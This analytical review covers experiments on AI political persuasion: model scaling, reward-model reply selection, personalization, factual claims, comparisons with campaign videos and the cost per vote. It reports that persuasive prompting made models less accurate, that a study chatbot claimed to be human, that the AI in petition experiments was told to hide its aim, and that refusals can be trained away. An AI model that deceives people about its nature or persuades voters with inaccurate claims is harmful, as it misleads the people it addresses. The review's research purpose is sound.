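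Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that model size may matter more in conversations than in single messages. There is some support for this among the largest models, where the curve for messages seemed to flatten and the curve for conversations did not. The slopes alone don't show it, because one study measured scale in parameters and the other in computation. A conversation gives a capable model more chances to use its knowledge, such as by answering objections as they come up, which a single 200-word message can't do.

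### What a logarithmic curve implies

On the curve for conversations, the gain from a larger model is

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computation ÷ old computation)

Doubling the computation therefore adds about half a point. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, gaining five points takes 3.14 tenfold increases (5 ÷ 1.59), or about 1,400 times the computation. The table shows how much this depends on the slope, using the estimate and both ends of its confidence interval.

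| Extra persuasion | Computation needed at 1.59 points per tenfold increase | At 2.13 points | At 1.07 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4.3 times | 2.9 times | 8.6 times |
| 3.5 points | 160 times | 44 times | 1,900 times |
| 5 points | 1,400 times | 220 times | 47,000 times |
| 10 points | 1.9 million times | 50,000 times | 2.2 billion times |

At the central estimate, the bottom row is mostly extrapolation, because it goes far beyond the range of models in the experiments. But even the more modest rows show the marginal return falling steeply. After a tenfold increase in computation, the next unit of computation adds only a tenth as much as before.

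Campaigns don't pay to train the models, so these returns are less discouraging for them than they look. AI companies build larger models to write software, do research and answer questions, and a campaign that rents one gets any extra persuasiveness as a by-product. If the computation used to train the best available models grew fivefold every year, the curve implies that they would become about 1.1 points more persuasive each year.

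A campaign does have to pay to run the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a conversation costs one cent with a small model and ten cents with one ten times larger, and that the larger model raises the effect by 18%, from 9 points to 10.6. If voters are already willing to talk, the campaign should use the small model and hold ten times as many conversations for the same money. If it must spend a dollar to get each voter to talk, the larger model raises the total cost per conversation by only 9%, from $1.01 to $1.10, and is the better buy. A larger model is therefore worth paying for mainly when getting voters to talk is expensive.

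### What post-training adds

The experiments included two versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and March 2025. They are probably the same size, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. By the formula above, a gain that large would take about 160 times the computation. *How do AI models persuade?*, an article by AISI, the British government institute that helped run the study, attributes the difference to post-training. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its methods for outsiders to tell which change was responsible.

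The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. Their most successful method was reward modelling, in which they trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model scored highest.

Reward modelling made open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. It raised the effect of a small 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. The reward model replaces the surveys that make ordinary message testing expensive, though someone must first pay for the conversations that train it.

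The gain was much smaller for commercial models, averaging 0.6 points. The researchers think this may be because these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the scorer less to choose between.

The small model matched a large one with help from a scorer that was itself a large model, a version of GPT-4o, and after tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. The experiment therefore does not show that anyone with a laptop could build a highly persuasive AI, although the result is often taken to mean that. A group without access to commercial models would need to build its scorer from an open model, which the researchers did not test.

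They also tried supervised fine-tuning, training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. By contrast, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations in an experiment where 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. A further training stage that used pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing.

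The larger study is the better guide. Dalmiere and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with one they had trained on conspiracy websites, so the fine-tuning may partly have repaired damage from that training. Their texts from GPT-4 also had no more effect than a neutral text, which conflicts with the other experiments and suggests that their test was not very sensitive. Still, the studies disagree, so nobody can assume that a given kind of training will work on every model.

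### Tailoring the argument to the person

Many warnings about AI persuasion concern personalization, which means using information about someone to choose the arguments most likely to sway them. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalization in the conversation experiments. They told the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, fine-tuned models on personal data such as age, gender, education, ideology and party, and gave such data to the scorer. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one.

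Earlier studies also found little benefit from tailoring AI messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 wrote for individual readers were no more persuasive, on average, than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage from tailoring either.

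A 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues seems to contradict this. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human did. But the human had no personal information, so the comparison combines the effect of personalization with the difference between a human and an AI.

Personalizing a chatbot with data bought in advance may also add little on average because the voter supplies the most useful information during the conversation. A chatbot that responds to a voter's objections is already adapting to that voter, even if it knows nothing about their age or party. A campaign could therefore get most of the benefit of personalization without paying to build a file on each voter.

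### More claims, with diminishing returns

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The AI moved people by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Storytelling and other techniques were less effective than facts and evidence. Two of them were also less effective than the basic instruction: appealing to the person's moral values, and listening at length before arguing.

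Each additional claim that a prompt produced was associated with an average of 0.30 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness, and for 75% among models with developers' own post-training. This would also help explain the benefits of size and post-training, since changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it produce more claims.

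However, the prompts changed much more than the number of claims, so this does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts is 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Telling some newer models to concentrate on facts also made them less persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports an experiment that limited how much an AI could write. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. That is about 0.17 points per claim, a little over half the rate in the earlier experiments, where conversations contained far fewer claims. Across the paper's groups of humans and AI models, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Claims therefore also seem to have diminishing returns, so going from 5 to 10 helps about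 as much as going from 20 to 40.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The coached champion debaters persuaded people as well as the restricted AI did, even though the reported figures imply that they made fewer than five claims per conversation. Either their claims were better chosen or they persuaded people in other ways.

### The loss of accuracy

Producing more claims made the models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversation experiments, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the prompt asked for facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. That version's claims were about 13 points less likely to be accurate than those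 of its less persuasive predecessor.

The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. If so, inaccuracy is a symptom of diminishing returns, because the model uses its best evidence first.

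In the experiments with expert humans, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims might be more likely to be exposed in an election, since opponents and journalists have a reason to expose them. That risk would be greater for a campaign that publishes its chatbot's arguments than for one whose chatbot argues with voters in private.

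### How far the methods go together

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive a combination of the best model, prompt, post-training and personalization would be. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose settings were predicted to be most persuasive, then measured how far those conversations had moved people. The shift was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setting, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. By the formula for size, gaining the extra 6.5 points through model size alone would take about 12,000 times the computation.

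The 15.9-point effect is the best result from the methods the study tried, not a limit on how far people can be persuaded. For example, the scorer could only choose between replies written under the same prompt, so a scorer with a wider choice might do better. The estimate also comes from only 500 conversations, so chance alone could shift it by a point or two. Almost 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

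Part of the effect depended on having a conversation. GPT-4o was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points (52%) more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction in their smaller experiments. The larger study is good evidence that the advantage is real for these models, but it may depend on how the conversation works and how capable the AI is.

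About a month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the change in their opinions. In the experiments with expert humans, which used newer models, an initial effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9 after five to ten months, about 14% of its original size. If the effect had kept fading at the first month's rate, practically nothing would have remained after ten months. The studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time and that a small part of it may last.

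### Newer models

The curve for size is a poor guide to models released since 2025, because it measures only the computation used in initial training. Since then, AI has improved largely through better algorithms and post-training. If a company learns to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the curve predicts that the new model will be less persuasive, even though it may be just as persuasive.

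The experiments with expert humans ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Across the first two studies, AI moved people by 13.9 points. That is 3.3 points more than Hackenburg and colleagues had found a year earlier with the same kind of factual prompt, but the comparison doesn't reliably measure progress. The later experiments used only ten issues, chosen by the debaters as those they could argue most persuasively, and these may have been easier for the AI too.

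Tests without human participants cover more recent models but provide less evidence about voters. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. In most of the tests, an AI took the place of the person being persuaded. Two of the nine came from OpenAI. In one, the model plays a con artist who tries to get another AI to donate money. In the other, it tries to get another AI to say a code word without that AI noticing.

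The models' persuasiveness rankings varied from test to test. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.25, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The rankings roughly followed general ability on most tests of honest argument, but not on most tests of manipulation.

This makes it hard to use the scores that AI companies publish. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that developers report several such tests side by side under the heading of persuasion, as if they measured one skill. A high score at getting another AI to donate money is weak evidence that a model can change a voter's mind on taxes. If the next model scored higher on that test, it would not show that political persuasion had also improved.

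A low score may also just mean that the model refused to take part. Some models refused some tasks but not others, which lowered agreement between the tests by about a quarter. Most refusals were on manipulative tasks. Refusals offer limited protection against a determined persuader, who can take an open model and train them away. Dalmiere and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter model before training it to persuade.

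## Whether AI conversations persuade more than campaign advertising

A conversation with a recent AI model changes political opinions more than a campaign advertisement does, at least when researchers pay people to take part. In the best direct comparison, the AI had about one and a half times the effect of a campaign video. That effect would still be small in a US presidential race, but AI conversations have moved people several times as far in other elections.

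### Three national elections

Between August and November 2024, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). Participants rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after exchanging three rounds of messages with the AI over about eight minutes. They also said how they would vote if the election were that day.

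The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The table shows the gap between people who talked to one candidate's AI and people who talked to the rival's. The figures for these two countries come from the 766 people in Canada and 523 in Poland whose AI had the standard instructions.

| Election | Gap in preference, 0 to 100 scale | 95% confidence interval | Gap in the share who would vote for each candidate |
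|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 points | 2.0 to 3.7 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 10.0 points | 7.5 to 12.6 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 9.9 points | 6.7 to 13.2 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These gaps overstate the effect of one AI on a voter, because the two AIs pulled people in opposite directions and nobody had a neutral conversation. The effect of a single AI is about half the gap, or 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland. The ten-point shift that Smithsonian magazine reports for Canada and Poland is as large as the whole gap.

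Some people also changed which candidate they said they would choose, which partly answers the objection that attitude scales don't measure votes. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that someone who moves from 100 to 98 on such a scale has conceded nothing that matters. Averaging the two American figures for vote choice and halving the result gives about 1.3 points of vote share for each AI. These figures measure only stated intentions. The researchers told participants the experiment's purpose before election day to avoid affecting the election.

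The effects were even larger for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who talked to an AI that argued for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose AI argued against it. Among 99 strong opponents, the AI raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control group.

As with television advertising, persuasion was weakest in the US presidential race. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that more facts made little difference. That would be a case of diminishing returns to information. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiments also differed in their instructions, their AI models and the number of parties competing. Canadians and Poles were choosing national leaders too, so the prominence of the office can't fully explain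 the difference.

The researchers also told the American AI to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the other candidate's. The encouragement worked slightly, with supporters rating their chance of voting about 2 points higher after talking to their own side's AI than after talking to the rival's. The discouragement had no significant effect. In Canada neither candidate's AI significantly raised its supporters' chance of voting, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's did.

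More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered a follow-up survey. Lin and colleagues estimate that 34% of each person's initial change in preference remained, or 25% if everyone who didn't reply had gone back to their original view. These estimates include lasting changes that people would have made whichever AI they talked to. In a stricter test that compares the two groups directly, the gap between them was about 26% of its original size and no longer distinguishable from zero. The pro-Harris AI kept a significant advantage of 3.0 points in the share who would vote for Harris, but the corresponding advantage for the pro-Trump AI had disappeared. These data make the common claim that a third of the effect lasts plausible, but don't establish it.

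### Why older ads are a poor yardstick

Bailey and Torres write that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the average effect of ads that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. The two figures are not directly comparable. Likely Trump voters moved more than other participants (Smithsonian magazine reports a shift of more than two points among Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump AI). The 3.9-point figure is also a change from people's own earlier answers, whereas the ad studies compared average voters with a group that saw no political ad.

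The average effect of one AI on stated votes, about 1.3 points, is a fairer figure to compare with advertising. Coppock and colleagues found an average effect of 0.7 points for presidential ads in 2016, and Hewitt and colleagues found 0.8 points in 2020. By these estimates, an AI conversation has one and a half to two times the effect of an ad. Vargiu and Nai judged AI persuasion to be on a different scale from advertising. Lin and colleagues were more cautious, accepting in a reply published with the peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional ads, particularly in the United States.

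Even the fairer comparison is rough, because the studies involved different people, candidates and years. The mix of participants alone can change the estimate substantially. In an earlier study, a video against a higher minimum wage had shifted opinion by 9.7 points. Chen, Kalla and Le reweighted those results to match the participants in their new survey, and the estimate fell to 5.9 points, even though both groups came from the same recruitment site and differed only slightly on average. An AI with an effect of 8 points would therefore seem less persuasive than the video under the first estimate but more persuasive under the second.

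### AI and a campaign video in the same survey

Chen, Kalla and Le avoided this problem for one issue by testing AI and a video in the same experiment. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people and asked each about one of two policies: a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour, or lower college fees for illegal immigrants who live in the state. Some people talked to one of four AI models. Others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for the immigration policy. A control group saw nothing political.

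The researchers measured the share of people who took the persuader's side, however weakly. Someone who moved from indifference to mild support counted in full, while someone who moved from strong to mild opposition did not count. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with results measured in points on a 0 to 100 scale.

On immigration, the AI models raised support by 20.3 points on average and the video by 13.5. All four models did better than the video. A planned second comparison, on the minimum wage, failed because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The AI's effect on that issue was 13.6 points, well above the reweighted 5.9 points for the older video, but this again compares results from different studies.

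One video on one issue is weak evidence about campaign advertising in general. If this video was about average, a campaign could have improved on it by testing several. Under the assumptions used earlier for presidential ads, choosing the best of ten increases the effect by about a quarter over the average. That would raise this video's effect to about 17 points and close half the gap with AI.

The AI also took up more of people's time. It wrote 614 words in the median conversation, while a speaker says perhaps 150 in a one-minute video. The experiment shows that a conversation has a larger effect per person, but not whether it has a larger effect per minute. Several different videos, shown for as long as the conversation lasted, might have been just as persuasive.

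In a second experiment, in November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested newer models on 6,157 people. This time the AI always argued against the person's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. Every model had a larger effect when it argued for the two policies than when it argued against them. This may be because AI is better at arguing for liberal positions, or because the people who started out opposed were easier to persuade. The experiment did not include a video, so it doesn't show whether AI persuades more than advertising.

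Chen, Kalla and Le attribute AI's lead over the video to general improvement in the models since the 2025 study that found parity. The timing is consistent with this, but they did not retest the older model alongside the new ones, so other differences between the surveys may have contributed. General ability is also a poor predictor of which model persuades most. Grok 4's developer reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a demanding test of expert knowledge, but Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments.

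### Whether facts make the difference

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a prompt asking for facts and evidence made AI more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same prompt for half of their AI conversations and a basic instruction to persuade for the rest. The table shows the effects in points, with both issues combined.

| Model | Basic prompt | Facts prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
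| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The facts prompt seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that it made the GPT models less persuasive is stronger, because that effect appeared in both experiments. In the November experiment, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the basic prompt and the least persuasive with the facts prompt, so a conclusion about how dangerous it is could depend on which prompt was tested.

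Lin and colleagues told some of their AIs not to use facts. The gap between the rival AIs fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. A reviewer objected that the instructions also ruled out critical thinking and reasoned argument, which would handicap any persuader. Chen, Kalla and Le make a similar criticism. So the experiment shows that an AI needs some kind of substance to persuade, but it can't isolate the effect of facts.

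The two sets of results are compatible if facts have diminishing returns. Removing all facts makes an AI much less persuasive, while asking for more adds little when it already uses many. This would also fit the earlier finding that persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims.

Chen, Kalla and Le looked for other explanations by having an AI rate 4,790 of the conversations on ten persuasive strategies. Opinions shifted more in conversations where the AI suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, and less where it rebutted the person's views. Citing sources and numbers was not correlated with how much opinions shifted. Cause and effect could easily run the other way in these correlations, because an AI may suggest actions mainly to people who already agree with it and argue mainly with people who resist.

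### AI against human persuaders

A December 2025 meta-analysis seems to contradict the finding that AI has an advantage. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They found no detectable difference. The AI was on average 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

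But the meta-analysis mostly covers older AI models. The researchers stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 40% of participants were in tests of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Another 48% came from the 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues found parity, so the meta-analysis does not independently confirm that result.

The studies' results also varied much more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues tried to account for the variation using the AI model, the subject and the format (conversation or single message). When they analyzed all three together, conversations persuaded more than single messages, but GPT-3 also appeared more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. With only 12 results, the analysis was probably fitting noise, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

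*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns* describes a larger meta-analysis, in which Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments involving 53,977 people. They also found that AI and humans had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, although AI was less effective at changing people's intentions. Their review covered many kinds of AI communication, including newscasts.

Until about the middle of 2025, the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as ordinary campaign messages and skilled humans. The evidence that it is now more persuasive comes mainly from models released since then.

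### Getting people to act

Campaigns need people to act, at least to vote, but most of these experiments measured opinions. The best evidence on action comes from the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The 14,779 British participants talked for about seven minutes to an AI that either argued for a real petition, such as one for a more proportional voting system, or discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

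Signing a petition takes little effort, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, but their first study also included actions that required money or more effort. People who had talked to the persuasive AI gave the organisation 8 pence more from their bonus than the control group did, which raised the share they donated by about 5 percentage points. Participants could also raise money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the AI clicked 2.3 more times than the control group. The difference in clicks was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

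These results suggest that AI has less influence on actions that demand more of people, although clicks, pence and signatures are hard to compare. Voting is free, but people have to do it days or weeks after the conversation, without an AI on the screen to prompt them.

The AI versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and how much people learned may help explain why. Attitudes changed more in versions where people said they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies, but the correlations between learning and signing were slightly below zero. In the second study, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for gaining signatures, at 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the AI combine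 all the strategies gained 23.7.

All eight strategies had people spend several minutes on a cause and then asked them to sign. They gained a similar number of signatures, so much of the effect may come from this shared format. A volunteer with a clipboard, or even a short written appeal, might have gained many of the same signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test an advertisement or a human persuader, but they reviewed earlier petition experiments and found that AI's effects were comparable to those of methods such as canvassing, and in many cases larger. This again relies on comparing very different studies.

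In the American election experiment, as with the petitions, AI changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already agree and encouraged action mainly among those who did. This makes it harder to say how AI compares with advertising in an election, because Chen, Kalla and Le compared AI with a video only on opinions. Even if AI has a large advantage in changing opinions, it may have a smaller one, or none, in getting supporters to vote.

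### Paid attention and immediate answers

All these experiments paid people to take part, and paid participants rarely drop out. In the American election experiment, 94% of those who completed the opening questions also finished the conversation and the questions after it. Reviewers objected that people who join a survey and agree to chat with an AI may be unusually open to its arguments, and Lin and colleagues agreed that this could inflate the effects. They also found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade and that people more involved in politics were harder to persuade, though distrustful and politically involved people still shifted their views.

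Chen, Kalla and Le partly answer this objection, because they paid the people who watched the video too. If payment made everyone equally attentive, the AI's advantage should remain. But a conversation takes more effort than a video, because people have to keep replying, whereas they can take in part of an ad without meaning to. Outside a survey, the people whose views would have changed most may be the first to stop replying.

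Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That may have made them warier, in which case an AI that hid its purpose could be more persuasive. In the petition experiments, the researchers told the AI to hide its aim, but the two sets of experiments measured such different things that comparing them can't show how much this mattered.

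Finally, most of the results come from questions people answered within minutes of the conversation, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. Ads have the same problem, and their effects may fade faster. Hill and colleagues estimated that 5% to 10% of a presidential ad's effect remains after six weeks, while estimates from the American election experiment suggest that between a quarter and a third of the AI's effect remains after more than a month. If both are right, an AI conversation in September could have several times as much effect by election day as an ad shown then, even if their initial effects were equal. This difference would matter more than the AI's initial advantage, but it rests on another comparison between separate studies. Chen, Kalla and Le recorded opinions only immediately afterwards, so their experiment can't show whether the AI's lead over the video would have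 grown or disappeared.

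## What it costs to get voters to talk to an AI

Researchers who advertised for people to discuss politics with a chatbot paid two to four dollars per conversation, including about five cents for the AI. Only about one in a hundred people who saw the ads responded, even when offered payment. On most plausible assumptions, a campaign could gain votes more cheaply with video ads, though the comparison depends mainly on how much of a video's effect remains outside a survey.

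### Two experiments that ended in a tie

Chen and colleagues ran these recruitment trials in early 2025, alongside two survey experiments with a total of 10,417 people. The first experiment was about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Some participants talked to Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing undocumented students who did well at school but couldn't afford college. The researchers chose this video because it had been very persuasive in earlier research. A control group watched a video on an unrelated subject.

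The chatbot's instructions drew on training materials for canvassers. The researchers told it to listen, name the person's emotions, use simple language and keep each reply to 60 words. It claimed to be human in about half of the conversations, and this made no detectable difference to its effect.

The chatbot and the video were about equally persuasive. On an index of three questions about benefits for illegal immigrants, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20 points.

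Chen and colleagues based their cost estimates on the share of people who supported the policy. They report that both persuaders raised this share by about 13 percentage points at first and that about 5 points remained after five weeks. They give these figures for the question about college fees, but their appendix lists the chatbot's effect on that question as 15.5 points at first and 6.9 later. The 13 and 5 are closer to the average across all three questions. Using 6.9 instead of 5 would make each vote in their estimates about a quarter cheaper without changing the ranking.

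The second experiment used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and videos of 30 to 60 seconds, the usual length of a campaign ad. It covered three policies and measured opinions only immediately afterwards. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the persuader's side.

| Position the persuader argued for | Chatbot | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Lower college fees for illegal immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
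| Keeping the federal minimum wage at $7.25 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Letting transgender people use the restroom that matches their gender | 6.0 | 9.8 |

Across the three policies, the chatbot and the videos persuaded about the same share of people. On the full five-point scale, the videos did better by 0.06 points, a small difference that probably isn't due to chance. The newer models that beat a campaign video in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment wrote more than twice as many words per conversation, so some of the improvement may come from length.

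### How the researchers put a price on a vote

If both persuaders work equally well on people who pay attention, the cheaper one is the one that gets their attention for less money. Chen and colleagues calculated a cost per vote for each by dividing the cost of one contact by its lasting effect. A "vote" here is a person who supports the policy five weeks later and otherwise wouldn't have. Votes for a candidate are usually harder to gain, so these costs are not directly comparable with the estimated $365 per vote for television in a presidential race.

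In February 2025 the researchers spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot. The ads reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. Advertising cost $3.63 per conversation, and running the model added about $0.05, bringing the total to $3.68. If 5 in 100 conversations gain a lasting supporter, each vote takes 20 conversations and costs about $74.

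In March the researchers offered a $1 gift card for having a conversation. They spent $96.35 on ads and $168 on gift cards, and 102 people typed at least one message. Each conversation cost $2.64 and each vote $53. This was cheaper even though the person said nothing in 59% of the conversations. Since only 102 people replied to the chatbot, at least 66 of the 168 gift cards must have gone to people who never did. If the researchers had paid only those who replied, and the same people had still taken part, a vote would have cost about $40.

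They also priced conversations on Prolific, the website where they had recruited paid research participants for both experiments. Each conversation cost $2.39, including the participant's payment, the website's fee and the computation, or $48 per vote.

The estimate for the video uses the practitioners' price of $50 per thousand impressions, or 5 cents each. It assumes that an unskippable YouTube ad has 1% of the effect it would have in a survey, which reduces the lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. At that rate, gaining one vote takes 2,000 impressions and costs $100.

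*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the result as $48 to $75 per voter for AI and $100 for traditional methods. Chen and colleagues call the calculation a bounding exercise, and they chose assumptions that make the video look expensive. Those assumptions are sensible for checking whether AI might be dangerous, but they give a poor estimate of which method is cheaper.

### How much of a video's effect survives

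Chen and colleagues chose 1%, the lowest guess from the experts they consulted, because field experiments often find very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. With the median guess of 14%, a vote gained by video would cost about $7 instead of $100, and the ranking would reverse.

The calculation is very sensitive to this number because a video impression is cheap. A conversation recruited through the unpaid Meta ads costs about 74 times as much. Both have the same effect in a survey, so the conversation is the better buy only if the share of that effect it keeps in real life is more than 74 times the video's share. Even if the conversation keeps the full effect, the video is the better buy if it keeps more than about 1.4%, or about 2.1% when the conversation is recruited through Prolific.

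Hewitt and colleagues' independent estimate is also about 1%, but it applies to the effect immediately after viewing, whereas Chen and colleagues apply their 1% to what is left after five weeks. If 1% is applied to the video's initial 13-point effect instead, a vote costs about $38, less than with any of the three ways of recruiting people to chat.

The cost per vote also depends on the price of the ads. According to Google's own figures, unskippable YouTube ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand impressions, far below the $50 that practitioners reported. At those prices a vote costs $5 to $16, even if only 1% of the effect survives. The table shows the cost per vote under these and other assumptions.

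| Assumption | Video ad | Meta, unpaid | Meta, $1 reward | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' own | $100 | $74 | $53 | $48 |
| Ad keeps 1% of its initial effect | $38 | $74 | $53 | $48 |
| Ad costs $8.10 per thousand | $16 | $74 | $53 | $48 |
| Ad keeps 14% of its lasting effect | $7 | $74 | $53 | $48 |
| Same, and Meta conversations keep half | $7 | $147 | $106 | $48 |
| Same, and Meta conversations keep 14% | $7 | $526 | $377 | $48 |

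The estimate favours the video in one respect, because it combines the lasting 5-point effect of the three-minute film with the price of a much shorter ad. The 43-second immigration ad in the second experiment was about as persuasive at first, but nobody measured how quickly its effect faded.

### Whether conversations keep their full effect

Chen and colleagues did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. It makes sense to discount it less than the video's, because someone who has clicked on an invitation and typed a reply is paying attention, while an ad can play to someone who is looking elsewhere. The price of a conversation also includes the cost of showing the invitation to everyone who ignored it.

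The full effect is still too high an estimate for people who arrive through an ad. Chen and colleagues judged from the transcripts that their survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people they recruited on Meta. The cost estimates also count a conversation once someone has typed one message, while the median survey participant typed four. Counting only the 73 people in the paid Meta trial who typed at least two messages would raise the cost per vote from $53 to $73. People who click on an invitation to discuss immigration may also already agree with the chatbot, leaving fewer to persuade.

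The Prolific figure is more reliable because a campaign that recruited there would reach the same kind of people as the experiments did. The table therefore keeps it at $48 throughout.

With only 55 conversations, the true cost of a conversation through the unpaid ads could easily lie between about $2.80 and $4.90. The lasting effect is even less certain. Its standard error is about 1.5 points, so the data are compatible with a true effect of 2 points, which would mean $184 per vote, or 8 points, which would mean $46. The $48, $53 and $74 estimates are too close to show which way of recruiting people is best.

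The cost also depends on the issue. On transgender rights, the chatbot's initial effect was only 6 points. If that effect faded as quickly as the one on immigration, a vote gained through the unpaid Meta ads would cost about $160.

Votes for a presidential candidate would cost more. In the experiments before the 2024 election, one conversation gained a candidate about 1.3 points of stated vote share. At $3.68 per conversation, that is about $280 per vote if the conversation takes place just before people vote. If it takes place more than a month earlier and a quarter to a third of the effect remains, a vote costs roughly $800 to $1,100. Television costs $365 per vote, so conversations might compete with it in the last few days of a presidential race, but probably not earlier. The television figure comes from real election results, while the AI figures assume that people recruited through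 ads respond as strongly as paid survey participants. In Canada, where a conversation gained about 4.6 points, a vote would cost about $80 if the conversation took place just before the election.

### Why cheaper computing barely lowers the price

Computation was about 1.4% of the cost of a conversation in the unpaid Meta trial, so free AI models would lower the cost per vote only from $74 to $73. AI has already removed most of the cost of holding a conversation, and the remaining money goes to finding people willing to have one.

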